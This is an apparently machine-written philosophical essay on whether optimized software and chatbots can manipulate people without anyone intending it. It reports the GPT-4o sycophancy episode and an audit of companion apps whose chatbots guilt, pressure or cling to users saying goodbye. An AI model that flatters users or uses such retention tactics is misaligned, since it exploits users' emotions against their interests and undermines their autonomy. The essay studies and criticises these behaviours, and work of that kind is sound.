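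An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but soon tire of. But a longer horizon also made the conspiracy videos profitable, and someone who depends on a chatbot for reassurance may keep reporting satisfaction for a long time.

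Both accounts come from the company, and neither includes the results of the A/B test or the weight of the new reward. But if they are accurate, the episode is closer to the philosophers' thought experiment than anything that happened at Credit Karma or Amazon. The company optimized for approval and got a model that encouraged people's anger and doubts, which nobody there appears to have wanted. The thought experiment fits less well after the A/B test, because people then decided to release a model that some of the company's testers had doubts about.

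### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations for each app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, suggested that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted at something the user would miss out on.

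PolyBuzz gave such replies 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. In a separate check of real conversations from three other sets of chatbot users, only 12% to 23% included an explicit goodbye, so many users would never see one of these replies.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six responses. Participants could then leave or keep chatting. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

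| Response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it's too soon to leave | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. People weren't staying because they enjoyed it. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the users had said again that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight in the evening to a chatbot that had described grabbing their arm.

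Suppose an operator tested these six replies, with time spent as the target metric and intention to quit as a guardrail. "One more thing" would win easily. It kept people longest, and it made them no more likely to say they would quit than the neutral farewell did, although they rated it more manipulative.

De Freitas and colleagues say that these replies from companion apps could come from optimization, developers' instructions or fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether designers know how common such replies are. The researchers don't claim that a test or training process selected them.

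The difference between Flourish and the other five apps suggests that a company's aims matter, since the others earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. But Flourish is only one app, and its instructions and underlying model may also differ from the others'. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so the companions can't have learned them from long interaction with that user.

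There are less sinister explanations. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many possessive lovers, and a companion that grabs somebody's arm sounds like a character in role-play fiction. A model could produce such a line even if training never rewarded it. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters themselves, so the possessiveness might come from a user's description of the character.

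Even then, selection could have played a part. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked at random from the popular characters that the apps displayed. If characters become popular partly because people find them hard to leave, an app that promotes popular characters will promote clingy ones, even if nobody trains them further or decides to make them clingy. The audit recorded only what the companions said, so to distinguish these explanations, somebody would also need the companies' instructions to their models, their training rewards and the replies from before and after training.

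## Does manipulation need someone who intends it?

Suppose a companion-app company's records showed that nobody there had ever wanted its chatbots to cling to people. The chatbots' replies would read the same and keep users just as long. Some philosophers would still deny that the replies were manipulation, because they think manipulation requires a person who intends something. They disagree about what that person must intend, and an operator who runs A/B tests may have one of the intentions they propose but not the others.

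### Why require intent at all?

Without some requirement of this kind, many accidents would count as manipulation. In *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) imagine a man called Daniel who has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his ex-partner, feels a rush of longing and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger was only shopping, but has given Daniel a desire that is bad for him without offering him a reason.

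Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives a similar case involving technology. On an invented social media site, Alice scrolls through photos of her friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. The site's algorithm then shows her an ad for concert tickets, because it has learned that people like her tend to click on such ads after seeing party photos. In a second version, her friend Brandon happens to message her at that moment to suggest the concert instead of the algorithm showing her an ad. Alice is in no better state to decide than in the first version, but nobody would accuse Brandon of manipulating her, since he didn't know what she had been looking at.

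Intent also helps to explain blame. If a friend upsets you on purpose to get his way, you have much more reason to be wary of him than if he did it by accident, because he may well do it again when it suits him. An accusation of manipulation carries this sort of warning, which would be much weaker if the word covered Brandon too.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, add a reason that concerns the person being influenced. They define manipulation as hidden influence, and require that someone intend the influence to be hidden. People know that causes they are unaware of shape their decisions all the time, and they still feel that the decisions are their own. But they assume, and ought to be able to assume, that nobody is secretly meddling with those decisions.

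However, Susser and colleagues judge companies by a different standard, because outsiders can rarely check whether an influence succeeded. They ask whether a company engaged in "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They describe these practices as hidden, exploiting weaknesses in people's decision-making and targeting particular people, but don't list intent as a feature.

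One of their examples shows how far the two standards can differ. When drivers tried to log off, Uber sent them messages saying, for instance, that they were $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulative, because drivers could see what the company was doing. They would worry if Uber secretly timed the messages to drivers' bills. But a contextual bandit could arrive at similar timing by itself. Even with no data about rent, it might learn that certain drivers keep working if they get a message in the last days of the month.

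In that case, nobody would have intended to hide anything, so by the definition this isn't manipulation, though the practice still has all three listed features. It is hard to say whether this is a manipulative practice, because the manipulation that a reasonable person should expect also requires intent.

### Three things an operator might intend

In the earlier language-learning app example, a guilt reminder ("You said you'd practise yesterday. We waited.") beat the plain one. The app's operator might intend the behaviour the reminder produces, the way it produces that behaviour, or for users to go wrong in some way. The table assumes the reminder began as a clumsy joke.

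| What the operator might intend | While the test runs | After learning why the reminder won, and keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Users come back | Yes | Yes |
| Users come back because they feel guilty | No | Yes, if it keeps the reminder for that reason |
| Users feel guilt that they have no reason to feel | No | Perhaps |

The last entry is uncertain because guilt brings people back whether or not they deserve to feel guilty, so an operator can want the guilt without having a view on whether it's appropriate. In contrast, when Credit Karma told people they were "pre-approved", the phrase got more clicks because people believed something untrue. Anyone who understood this and kept the phrase for its clicks was relying on people being mistaken.

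Robert Noggle's 1996 definition requires the third intention, since a manipulator must be trying to make someone fall short of the manipulator's own ideals. By this definition, if the app's staff sincerely thought that people who skip a lesson ought to feel guilty, they wouldn't be manipulating anyone by making them feel guilty. A test whose winner nobody has thought about is even further from meeting the definition.

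In a 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion or, when someone gives in to pressure, a choice against their own better judgement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, this definition doesn't include intent. On its own, it would cover the guilt reminder if the guilt is misplaced, no matter who or what selected the reminder. It would arguably cover Daniel's stranger too. Anyone who wants to apply the definition to software therefore has to add a condition that excludes accidents, and the traditional condition is intent.

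Graff doubts that we can find the relevant intention in a social media company. We could attribute it to the company as a whole, but most philosophers who accept group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. A company's public statements are also unreliable evidence of its intentions, because the company controls what it says. We could look for a particular employee with the intention, but companies can do things that no individual in them intended or could have foreseen. Finally, we could attribute the intention to the algorithm, but whether algorithms can have intentions is so controversial that Graff thinks nobody who wants to resist harmful online influence should rely on the claim that they can.

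The argument works better for some intentions than for others. Graff criticizes two philosophers for inferring a manipulative state of mind from Google's advice that app makers "consider multiple monetization models" to maximize revenue. Graff points out that the advice shows a wish for money, not what kind of influence is supposed to produce it. But in an A/B test, somebody had to enter the desired behaviour as the target metric, so the wish for it is on record. We don't need a theory of group minds to know that the app's operator wants people to come back within a day. The second and third intentions, however, may be impossible to find.

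### Wanting the result and not caring how

If manipulation requires intending the way a message influences people, companies can avoid manipulating users by not finding out why their messages work. A company whose reminder won an A/B test by making users feel guilty would be manipulating them if it learned this and kept the reminder, but not if it never asked why the reminder won. This seems the wrong way to distribute blame, and we don't judge people this way. Suppose a manager tells a salesman to get a widow's signature by Friday and adds that he doesn't want to know how. The salesman frightens her into signing. The manager didn't intend to frighten her, but it would be odd to say that he had no part in manipulating her.

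Marcia Baron argues that manipulation can consist of "a combination of intent and recklessness", in which someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about how they do it. The manipulator needn't think of this as manipulation, or even be aware of having the aim.

Kate Manne also argues for a weaker requirement. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, yet it seems right to call the presents a manipulative attempt to do so. Manne also suggests that people can manipulate others even while consciously intending not to. Pepp and colleagues mention one of her cases, a character in a David Foster Wallace story who tries hard not to manipulate people and can't seem to help it.

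Joan is a weak precedent for the algorithm. Manne thinks that Joan's behaviour probably wouldn't be manipulative if she had no manipulative motive, conscious or unconscious, and an algorithm that compares return rates has no unconscious resentment to express. At most, the example shows that the aim can be unconscious, and someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates anybody. The example may apply to some of the people who run tests, though. A product manager whose bonus depends on return visits may sincerely see the guilt reminder as friendly banter, and the bonus may be why she sees it that way.

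Young children may be a closer match for A/B testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they sometimes behave manipulatively before they are old enough to have the complicated intentions that some theories of manipulation require. A two-year-old who has learned to get a biscuit by looking about to cry has tried several things and kept what worked, much as a test does. But the child both wants the biscuit and tries the ways of getting it, while in an A/B test the operator wants the visits and the software tries the messages.

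An operator who wants the behaviour and doesn't care how it comes about meets at least the first half of Baron's condition, because the aim is explicit in the target metric. The operator can have this aim while targeting a percentage, with no particular person in mind. We readily say that a demagogue in a stadium manipulates his audience, though he doesn't have particular people in mind either.

The second half depends on what recklessness means. Lawyers usually call people reckless if they knew of a risk and took it anyway, and negligent if they should have known of it. By that standard, a florist who switches on the testing feature in her website software and forgets about it isn't reckless, because it has never occurred to her that the winning wording might work by confusing people. A platform is reckless if its staff have read complaints about earlier winners and still let software deploy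 the next one unread. Baron also describes the mental element more broadly, as insufficient concern for the other person as an agent. The florist may not meet that description either, though she comes close.

An operator that doesn't care therefore meets the condition on either reading, provided it knows that some messages work by pressure or confusion. Few people who test messages for a living could claim not to know this. The way a test works supports this conclusion. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. A test with a single metric and no other checks likewise scores every sentence only by its effect on users. An operator that has chosen to learn about its users only through such tests has arranged not to find out whether it is giving them reasons.

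This doesn't make every careless test manipulation. If the plain reminder had won, the operator would have been just as reckless but would have manipulated nobody. Baron's condition covers only the operator's state of mind, so we still need an account of which influences are manipulative. Under this condition, whether an operator manipulates anyone also depends a good deal on luck, since two equally indifferent operators can run the same kind of test and only one may end up with a guilt trip. But luck makes the same difference between two drunk drivers when only one hits someone.

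A harder objection concerns messages that nobody has seen. When software assembles a message for one user, or a language model writes it, the operator has been reckless about the whole system, not about that message. An owner who lets an untrained dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites a child, but the owner hasn't bitten anyone. Similarly, someone who meets Baron's condition may be to blame for the influence without being a manipulator. The widow's case doesn't raise this difficulty, because the salesman who frightened her knew what he was doing.

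### When the designer took too little care

Another proposal is that the algorithm itself is manipulative if its designer was careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia sketches the idea in two sentences and names nobody who holds it. On this view, the florist's software might manipulate her customers if the company that built it should have been more careful, even if neither she nor the company ever thought about the risk.

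For the language app, taking enough trouble would have meant reading the guilt reminder before it went out and asking how it would bring people back, measuring something that pressure makes worse, and asking a few returning learners why they came back. With a contextual bandit, somebody also has to check what particular groups receive. If a language model writes the messages and keeps learning, somebody has to keep checking.

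How much care is enough also depends on what a designer can be expected to foresee, which depends on how specifically we describe the result. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives the example of an invented Instagram engineer whose algorithm ended up promoting extreme-right propaganda and guns. The engineer could hardly have predicted that combination. But the algorithm measured interest by how long people looked, and people obviously look at disturbing things too, such as car crashes. The engineer could have foreseen the general kind of result, and that seems to be enough to call the engineer careless.

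Other results are harder to anticipate. When Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking chatbot's lies, training produced a version that talked people out of booking instead. A few years earlier, a designer might reasonably have thought that a similar filter solved the problem. Designers have less of an excuse now that the experiment is public, because the standard of care rises with what people in the field know.

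On this proposal, if nobody could have foreseen the result, the designer took sufficient care and the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. This has a strange consequence for users. Two language apps could run identical software and settle on identical guilt reminders, even if one company took every reasonable precaution and the other took none. The proposal implies that only the second company's app manipulates its learners, although learners comparing the apps would find no difference.

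A defender can reply that lies work the same way. If two people say the same false sentence, only the one who knows it is false is lying. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a liar knows that the particular sentence is false, while the designer may have been careless about thousands of messages without having any attitude towards the one on the learner's phone.

The proposal may also be circular. Designers are supposed to make sure that the algorithm avoids manipulative influences on users. To do that, they have to know which influences are manipulative, and this can't depend on whether they took care to avoid them. The simplest repair is to borrow the wording of the original thought experiment and tell designers to avoid influences that would be manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately. This works, but it means that we can recognise the worrying influence before we know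 anything about the designer, and that whether the designer took care matters mainly for deciding whom to blame.

This kind of excuse also doesn't last, because complaints make the result foreseeable. Taken literally, the proposal implies that a reminder could become manipulative on the day someone reads the complaints, even if its wording stays the same. This sounds less strange if we treat that day as the point when the operator lost its excuse.

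### Keeping the word for people

Some philosophers are reluctant to say that the algorithm manipulates anyone. Sven Nyholm, also writing in Jongepier and Klenk's collection, starts from Baron's view that manipulativeness is a vice. Only beings that can act on moral reasons and answer for what they do can have vices, and no current technology qualifies. Technologies can still do some things human manipulators do, such as deceiving people or playing on their emotions, which Nyholm calls relating to people in a "manipulation-like" way. He compares this to a robot that shows the facial expressions of an emotion without feeling it.

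Calling such behavior "manipulation-like" rather than manipulation resolves very little, though the distinction is tidy. A user who stays up late because a chatbot seemed hurt wants to know whether the difference matters to her. If the pressure worked the same way and she lost as much sleep as she would have through real manipulation, the term mostly just avoids accusing the chatbot of a vice, and few people would have made that accusation.

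Nyholm also argues that we should see even very independent machines as members of a team with the people who design, monitor and update them, and that such a team can manipulate in the ordinary sense. He suggests that the platforms of Facebook, Twitter, Amazon, Netflix and Uber may sometimes work like this. The description fits a notification system with engineers in charge well, but we still have to say what somebody in the team must have intended. If wanting more visits is enough, the argument relies on a weak intent requirement like Baron's, and if it isn't, the team may contain no manipulator either.

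Pepp and colleagues discuss a more relaxed option, which is to keep saying that algorithms manipulate people but treat it as loose talk, as when we say that a thermometer tells us the temperature. Such talk could help in two ways. Treating an algorithm as if it had goals may help people predict what it will do. Alternatively, calling it manipulative may lead us to scrutinize it as we do people, and ask who is responsible for the harm and how to reduce it. On the second view, nobody has to imagine that YouTube's recommendation algorithm has a mind.

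They think pretending that something is a person helps only if it behaves enough like one, and they suggest that large organizations such as tobacco companies may not. They also leave open the possibility that talk of manipulative machines isn't useful at all and belongs to a bad folk theory of morality, although they doubt it. They find it most promising to adopt a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent.

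As long as everyone agrees that the app behaved badly, it makes no difference whether "manipulative" is meant literally or as loose talk. But an operator who disputes the charge can reply that calling an algorithm manipulative is only a figure of speech, and a critic who accepts the loose-talk view has to concede the point. The critic then has to explain what the algorithm did and why it was wrong without using the word.

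### Saying what is wrong without the word

Graff tries to do this by appealing to autonomy, people's ability to make their own choices and shape their own lives. He takes no position on whether the influence is manipulation. He considers online influence wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining somebody's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. The company in Alice's story either knew or should have known that its algorithm put users at risk, and it did nothing. This charge of negligence doesn't require showing that the company planned to mislead Alice or explaining how the algorithm selected the advertisement.

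Graff holds that people act autonomously when they can act on good reasons and when the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments and plans. With the guilt reminder, one condition can be met without the other. A woman who signed up to learn Spanish before her daughter's wedding in Madrid may do the lesson only because the app made her feel bad. Guilt is a poor reason for doing it, but the lesson fits her plans. It isn't obvious whether the reminder undermined her autonomy or helped her do what she had decided to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty with a more serious example, in which somebody manipulates a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner she has resolved to leave.

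The main objection is that the view counts too many things as manipulation. A bakery that vents its oven onto the pavement predictably gets people to buy buns on impulse, and it could stop. The makers of any television series with a cliffhanger also predictably influence viewers and could stop. Graff accepts that he has no sharp test for separating harmful influence from harmless influence, and offers warning signs that should prompt a closer look. Those signs may be all a regulator needs to get started, but Alice can't use them to determine whether anyone wronged her.

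Removing intent from the definition of manipulation also removes part of the older accusation. According to Benn and Lazar, manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines the target's autonomy, and partly because the manipulator treats the target as a subordinate whose will is there to be bent. Autonomy can be damaged without anyone intending it, but disrespect requires someone who shows it. An operator who doesn't care how its messages work could plausibly count as showing it.

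Benn and Lazar don't think either wrong is usually very serious for any one user, because a given message is unlikely to change what a given person does. (In the invented reminder test, the chance was about six in a thousand.) They argue that a method that is unlikely to work but happens to succeed shows less disrespect than one that is sure to work, so the individual user's complaint is also weaker.

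They are more worried about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which an influence that barely affects any individual reliably moves a population. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They are most troubled that a handful of companies can produce such shifts at all, and that the companies' only claim to this power is that users agreed to it. Each user accepted terms and conditions, but no single user could consent to the resulting system on everyone's behalf. So they see the basic problem as one of legitimacy, which would remain even if every employee of every platform had the best intentions.

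This objection doesn't help much in distinguishing one nudge from another. A platform that raised turnout by half a point with an accurate reminder of polling hours would exercise the same kind of unaccountable power as one that did it by frightening people, but most of us would still say the second did something worse. The objection also doesn't apply to the florist, whose website governs nobody. Benn and Lazar don't claim to have a remedy, because the obvious ones give more power either to the same companies or to governments.

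Anne Barnhill and Sophie Gibert question whether we need to settle the definition of manipulation first. When Barnhill proposed a definition in 2014, she was undecided about whether manipulation requires intent, and noted that people's intuitions differ. She now suggests that when somebody calls an online influence manipulative, we should find out which feature of it prompted the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. We can do this without a theory of manipulation. With the guilt reminder, the feature is presumably undeserved guilt. With the Uber messages timed to drivers' bills, it is that the company profits from the drivers' desperation without their knowing.

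Barnhill's advice is sensible, and it would have shortened many of the disputes in this field. But sometimes the intent is what people object to. People who find a message merely clumsy may be furious to learn that the company picked it to make them feel guilty. Anyone following the advice then has to ask whether intent makes an influence worse, which is close to the original dispute.

Gibert's claim that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right makes some cases easy. People plausibly have a right that a company not mislead them about whether they will get a credit card, and a misleading phrase infringes that right whether a copywriter planned it or it happened to survive a test. Her critics want her to show that every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes a right that we have independent grounds to believe in. The guilt reminder is a good test case,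 because it contains no outright lie, takes no money and leaves the learner free to ignore it. A right against it would have to be something like a right that companies not work on people's consciences for profit, and it's difficult to state such a right without referring to manipulation.

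## Can an influence be manipulative because of how it was selected?

If manipulation requires a manipulative intention, then whether the language app's reminder is manipulative depends on what somebody at the company was thinking, and perhaps nobody there was thinking about guilt at all. Some philosophers look instead at what the reminder does to learners, or at why learners receive it, and we can investigate both without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking.

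### Judging an influence by what it does

An influence-centred account defines manipulation by its effect on the target. Barnhill (2014), for example, defines it as a direct influence that makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. In her example, which Klenk (2021) quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

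Mike sincerely believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Noggle's 1996 definition depends on the influencer's own ideals, so under it Mike would not be manipulating her. On Barnhill's account, he can be manipulating Janice even though he thinks he is only making her feel as she should. The app's case likewise depends on whether people who skip a lesson deserve to feel guilty, not on whether its staff think they do.

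Allen Wood, also writing in 2014, describes manipulation by how it affects people's choices, and his account doesn't require anyone to intend the effect either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wants words like "manipulation" to refer to objective facts about a situation, which can give us reasons to condemn or approve of it. This approach suits interfaces well, because we can study how a button affects shoppers before we agree on whether it is wrong. Wood also thinks advertising often manipulates people without deceiving them, which he finds "more appalling than reassuring".

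On these accounts, the history of the guilt reminder is irrelevant to whether it manipulates. If it makes learners feel guilty when they have no reason to, it manipulates them, whether a copywriter planned this effect, the company kept the reminder because of a test, or somebody chose it at random.

This also makes the accounts too broad, as Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) argue with two cases in *Manipulative Machines*. In one, a stranger's resemblance to Daniel's ex-partner makes Daniel want to drink. In the other, a passer-by mistakes some mud for a crack and may step around it. Daniel falls short of an ideal for desire and the passer-by falls short of an ideal for belief, but neither the stranger nor the mud has manipulated anyone.

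A defender could exclude the mud and the shopping stranger by restricting the definition to things that do something to people. The definition would still include a faulty parking meter that displays the wrong time, which does something to drivers but doesn't manipulate them.

### Asking why the influence is there

Pepp and colleagues add a requirement about the influence's origin, which we can call the explanatory condition. They write in their Cardiff University post that a feature is manipulative only if it influences people in a way that tends to bypass their rational decision-making and is there partly because of this tendency.

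Daniel's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger's face looks as it does, and fooling people isn't why the mud is on the ground. But the invented Instagram algorithm shows propaganda partly because it keeps people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen to. The condition also covers ordinary manipulation, such as a marketing manager picking a label because it shames customers.

Chain letters give some intuitive support to the idea that an influence can be manipulative because of how it was selected. People are more likely to copy letters that threaten bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain, so those letters stay in circulation while duller ones disappear. We can call such a letter manipulative without knowing who wrote the first version or whether they meant the threat seriously.

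An A/B test meets the condition at some stages and not at others. Suppose again that the guilt reminder, B, began as a clumsy joke, and that its 300 extra returns came from guilt. While the test runs, a learner gets B because the software randomly put her in the second group. She would have got it even if it had no effect on anyone, so it doesn't manipulate her, however guilty she feels. After B wins, the condition is met, because she now gets B because it brought more people back, and it did that by making them feel guilty.

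So if she gets B on Monday during the trial and again on Friday after it has won, only Friday's message manipulates her. This sounds absurd, since she reads the same words and feels the same guilt. Pepp and colleagues could reply that Monday's message resembles the stranger in the shop, an accident that happened to affect her. She can complain on both days that the app made her feel guilty for no good reason. Only on Friday can she also complain that this is why she got the message. (If somebody had entered B in the trial because guilt trips had won before, she could make both complaints on Monday too.)

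With a bandit algorithm, there isn't a clear moment when the message becomes manipulative. The algorithm starts by choosing between A and B at random, and after 2,000 results it sends B about two-thirds of the time. At that point the earlier learners' guilt has raised this learner's chance of getting B from a half to about two-thirds, so their guilt only partly explains why she got B.

A variant can also win by luck. Suppose B makes learners feel guilty but brings nobody back, yet it passes the usual cut-off, as about 25 in 1,000 useless variants do. B goes out to every phone because of a sampling accident, so it isn't manipulation under the explanatory condition.

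Many real winners probably win partly through luck and partly through a real effect. If guilt raised the return rate by 0.1 percentage points, rather than the 0.6 that the test recorded, B would have had about a 7.5% chance of winning, compared with 2.5% for a reminder that had no effect. Guilt would then partly explain B's win, which is all the condition requires, so B would count as manipulation. But the operator couldn't tell B apart from a purely lucky winner from the test result.

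The explanatory condition doesn't exclude everything it should. A radio station may keep playing a song because it sticks in people's heads. The song affects listeners without giving them reasons, which is partly why it gets played, but few people would call it manipulative. The problem is that the idea of bypassing reason is too vague to distinguish a guilt trip from a catchy chorus. Adding the explanatory condition to Barnhill's definition works better, because having a tune in your head doesn't obviously make you fall short of any ideal.

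### Was it the guilt that won?

The software in the reminder test compared return rates and had no information about guilt. A critic can therefore say that it selected for returns and that the guilt was incidental.

In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. Balls of several sizes sit at the top of a tube divided by layers with smaller and smaller holes. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because a small red ball would have fallen through just as easily.

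Whether guilt is like size or like colour depends on whether B would have won without it. B ("You said you'd practise yesterday. We waited.") makes people feel guilty, but it also reminds them of a plan, which is a perfectly good reason to open the app. Suppose a third version read, "You planned to practise yesterday. Your lesson is still here." If it would also have brought back 5,300 people, the guilt was incidental, like the green paint. If it would have brought back only 5,000, like the plain reminder, the guilt made the difference. We can't settle this from the original test, but we could with an ablation test, which removes the suspect feature.

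Selecting for returns can also be selecting for guilt, if guilt causes the returns. The critic may be making the more general point that the software was selecting for returns even if guilt caused them, but this treats the measure of success and its cause as alternatives. When thick coats spread through a population of animals in a cold climate, they spread because the animals that have them leave more offspring, and we still say that there was selection for warmth. In an A/B test, the target metric corresponds to the number of offspring, and guilt can correspond to the warmth.

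The problem returns in a worse form when we ask which feature of a message made it succeed. Suppose the FTC is right that Credit Karma's "pre-approved" got more clicks because it made people feel certain. If the card companies really had approved all those members, the phrase would have been true, and it would presumably have got just as many clicks, because people click before they find out whether it is true. So the falsehood seems to have made no more difference than the colour of the balls. Likewise, undeserved guilt needn't bring people back any better than deserved guilt does. If this is correct, tests hardly ever select for falsehoods or misplaced emotions, and the explanatory condition applies to almost nothing.

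We can resolve this by looking at what the test compared. Credit Karma varied the wording while the facts stayed the same. The card companies were going to refuse some applicants, so an accurate wording would have left people with some doubt about approval. "Pre-approved" beat the more cautious wordings by making people more confident than they should have been. The hypothetical in which everybody is approved explains only why the phrase would also have done well at an honest company.

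On this answer, whether an influence counts as manipulative depends on which variants were tested. If all of them had said "pre-approved" and the shortest had won because it fitted on a phone screen, the test would not have selected for the false impression. The message would still create that impression, but the explanation would have to be something else, perhaps an earlier test or the copywriter's intention. If a shop copied a fake countdown timer from a competitor, the explanation may be a test that someone else ran.

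### The indifference view

Michael Klenk also asks how the operator, or its software, came to choose a message, but he looks for something missing from that explanation. His 2021 paper calls manipulation "careless influence". By its definition, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if

1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

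The second condition is about revealing reasons, so it can be met even when S has good reasons to act. A parent may know that a small child has good reasons to wear a coat, and still get the child to put it on by making a race of it. This is manipulation by Klenk's definition if the parent chose the race only because it works. He suspects that manipulation of this kind is often permissible.

Klenk focuses on the influencer because he thinks that what the influencer did can't depend on whether the target notices it. Suppose a car salesman says "imagine what your colleagues would think" and the buyer sees exactly what he is up to. If manipulation has to stay hidden, as Susser and colleagues hold, then the salesman did not manipulate the buyer. Klenk also worries that such a definition would encourage governments to educate the victims when they should be restraining the manipulators.

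*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) compares manipulation to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike liars, who want you to believe something false, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk later replaced the word "careless" with "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target.

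The definition still seems to need somebody with a purpose. Klenk (2024) addresses this in *Rethinking Manipulation* by letting a function replace an intention. A hard-to-cancel subscription has the function of locking customers in, and this function can explain its design even if nobody intended to lock them in. The FTC alleged that Amazon judged its cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented, and evidence of that kind would establish such a function. Klenk's own example is YouTube's "watch next" system, which optimizes for a goal without checking whether an extremist video gives the user a reason to watch it.

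On the indifference view, the guilt reminder is manipulative because the software kept it for its return rate and would have kept it even if it had given learners no reason to practise. Monday's message, sent during the trial, is also manipulative because its function was to help find whatever brings people back. The view therefore avoids the odd result that the same reminder manipulates the same learner on Friday but not on Monday. A message that won the trial by luck counts too, because the operator adopted it for the effect it seemed to have.

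However, the view also seems to cover the plain reminder. "Your lesson on the past tense is ready" is true and relevant, but if it had won, the software would have kept it for the same reason. Pepp and colleagues ask whether a message would have won without its bad influence, while Klenk asks whether the operator would have kept it even if it revealed no reasons.

The operator might say that whoever wrote the plain reminder meant to inform people. Klenk leaves open whose motives count when many people work on a system. He tentatively suggests that the motive to reveal reasons needn't be the only one or even the main one, so long as it helps to cause the choice across a range of circumstances. A platform could meet this standard by having an editor reject every reminder that doesn't tell learners something relevant, and letting the software choose among the rest. The software then couldn't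 choose an uninformative reminder, however many people it brought back.

### Truthful text that happens to sell

Suppose an online shop tests "Arrives Thursday 14 May" against "Arrives in 3–5 working days". The exact date is accurate, and it sells more because people who need a present by Friday know it will arrive in time. The shop's software keeps that wording because it sells more. If being selected this way makes the message manipulative, then much honest commerce is manipulative too.

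Klenk accepts this sort of result in his 2023 paper. He holds that a failed attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulation, but that an influence with another aim is manipulation even if it happens to reveal reasons. He imagines an organisation that explains its algorithm in a video. The organisation is manipulating users if it chose video to win their favour, even if the video explains the algorithm well, but not if it chose video because people learn well from videos.

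Replying to the objection in his 2021 paper, Klenk grants that very many sales will count as manipulative. He says this isn't necessarily a problem, because manipulative influence needn't be wrong, and that we should resist treating the word "manipulative" as negative.

Moti Gorin's example of a politician makes the reply more attractive than it first seems. She gives voters sound arguments, but only because she expects them to win her the election. Klenk thinks there is still something manipulative about her, since she cares only about what works. The shop resembles her in one important way, because its software would switch to vague delivery dates if they brought in more sales.

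That is worth knowing about how the shop chooses its wording, but it doesn't make the date itself suspect. Klenk also points out that a deceiver can accidentally make people believe something true. But the deceiver wanted them to believe something false, while the shop only wanted to sell things.

His reply also makes "manipulative" a less useful label. If it covers both a guilt trip and an accurate delivery date, then knowing that a message is manipulative does very little to help us decide whether to object to it. We need a second theory to pick out the bad cases, and our judgments will depend mostly on that theory.

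In his 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. In his example, Iago lies to Othello, violating Othello's entitlement to the truth, and this leads Othello to kill his wife. If Othello had got the same false belief from a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Iago had been a cyborg, Othello would still have been manipulated. Klenk concludes that people can be manipulated by technology whether or not it has any intentions.

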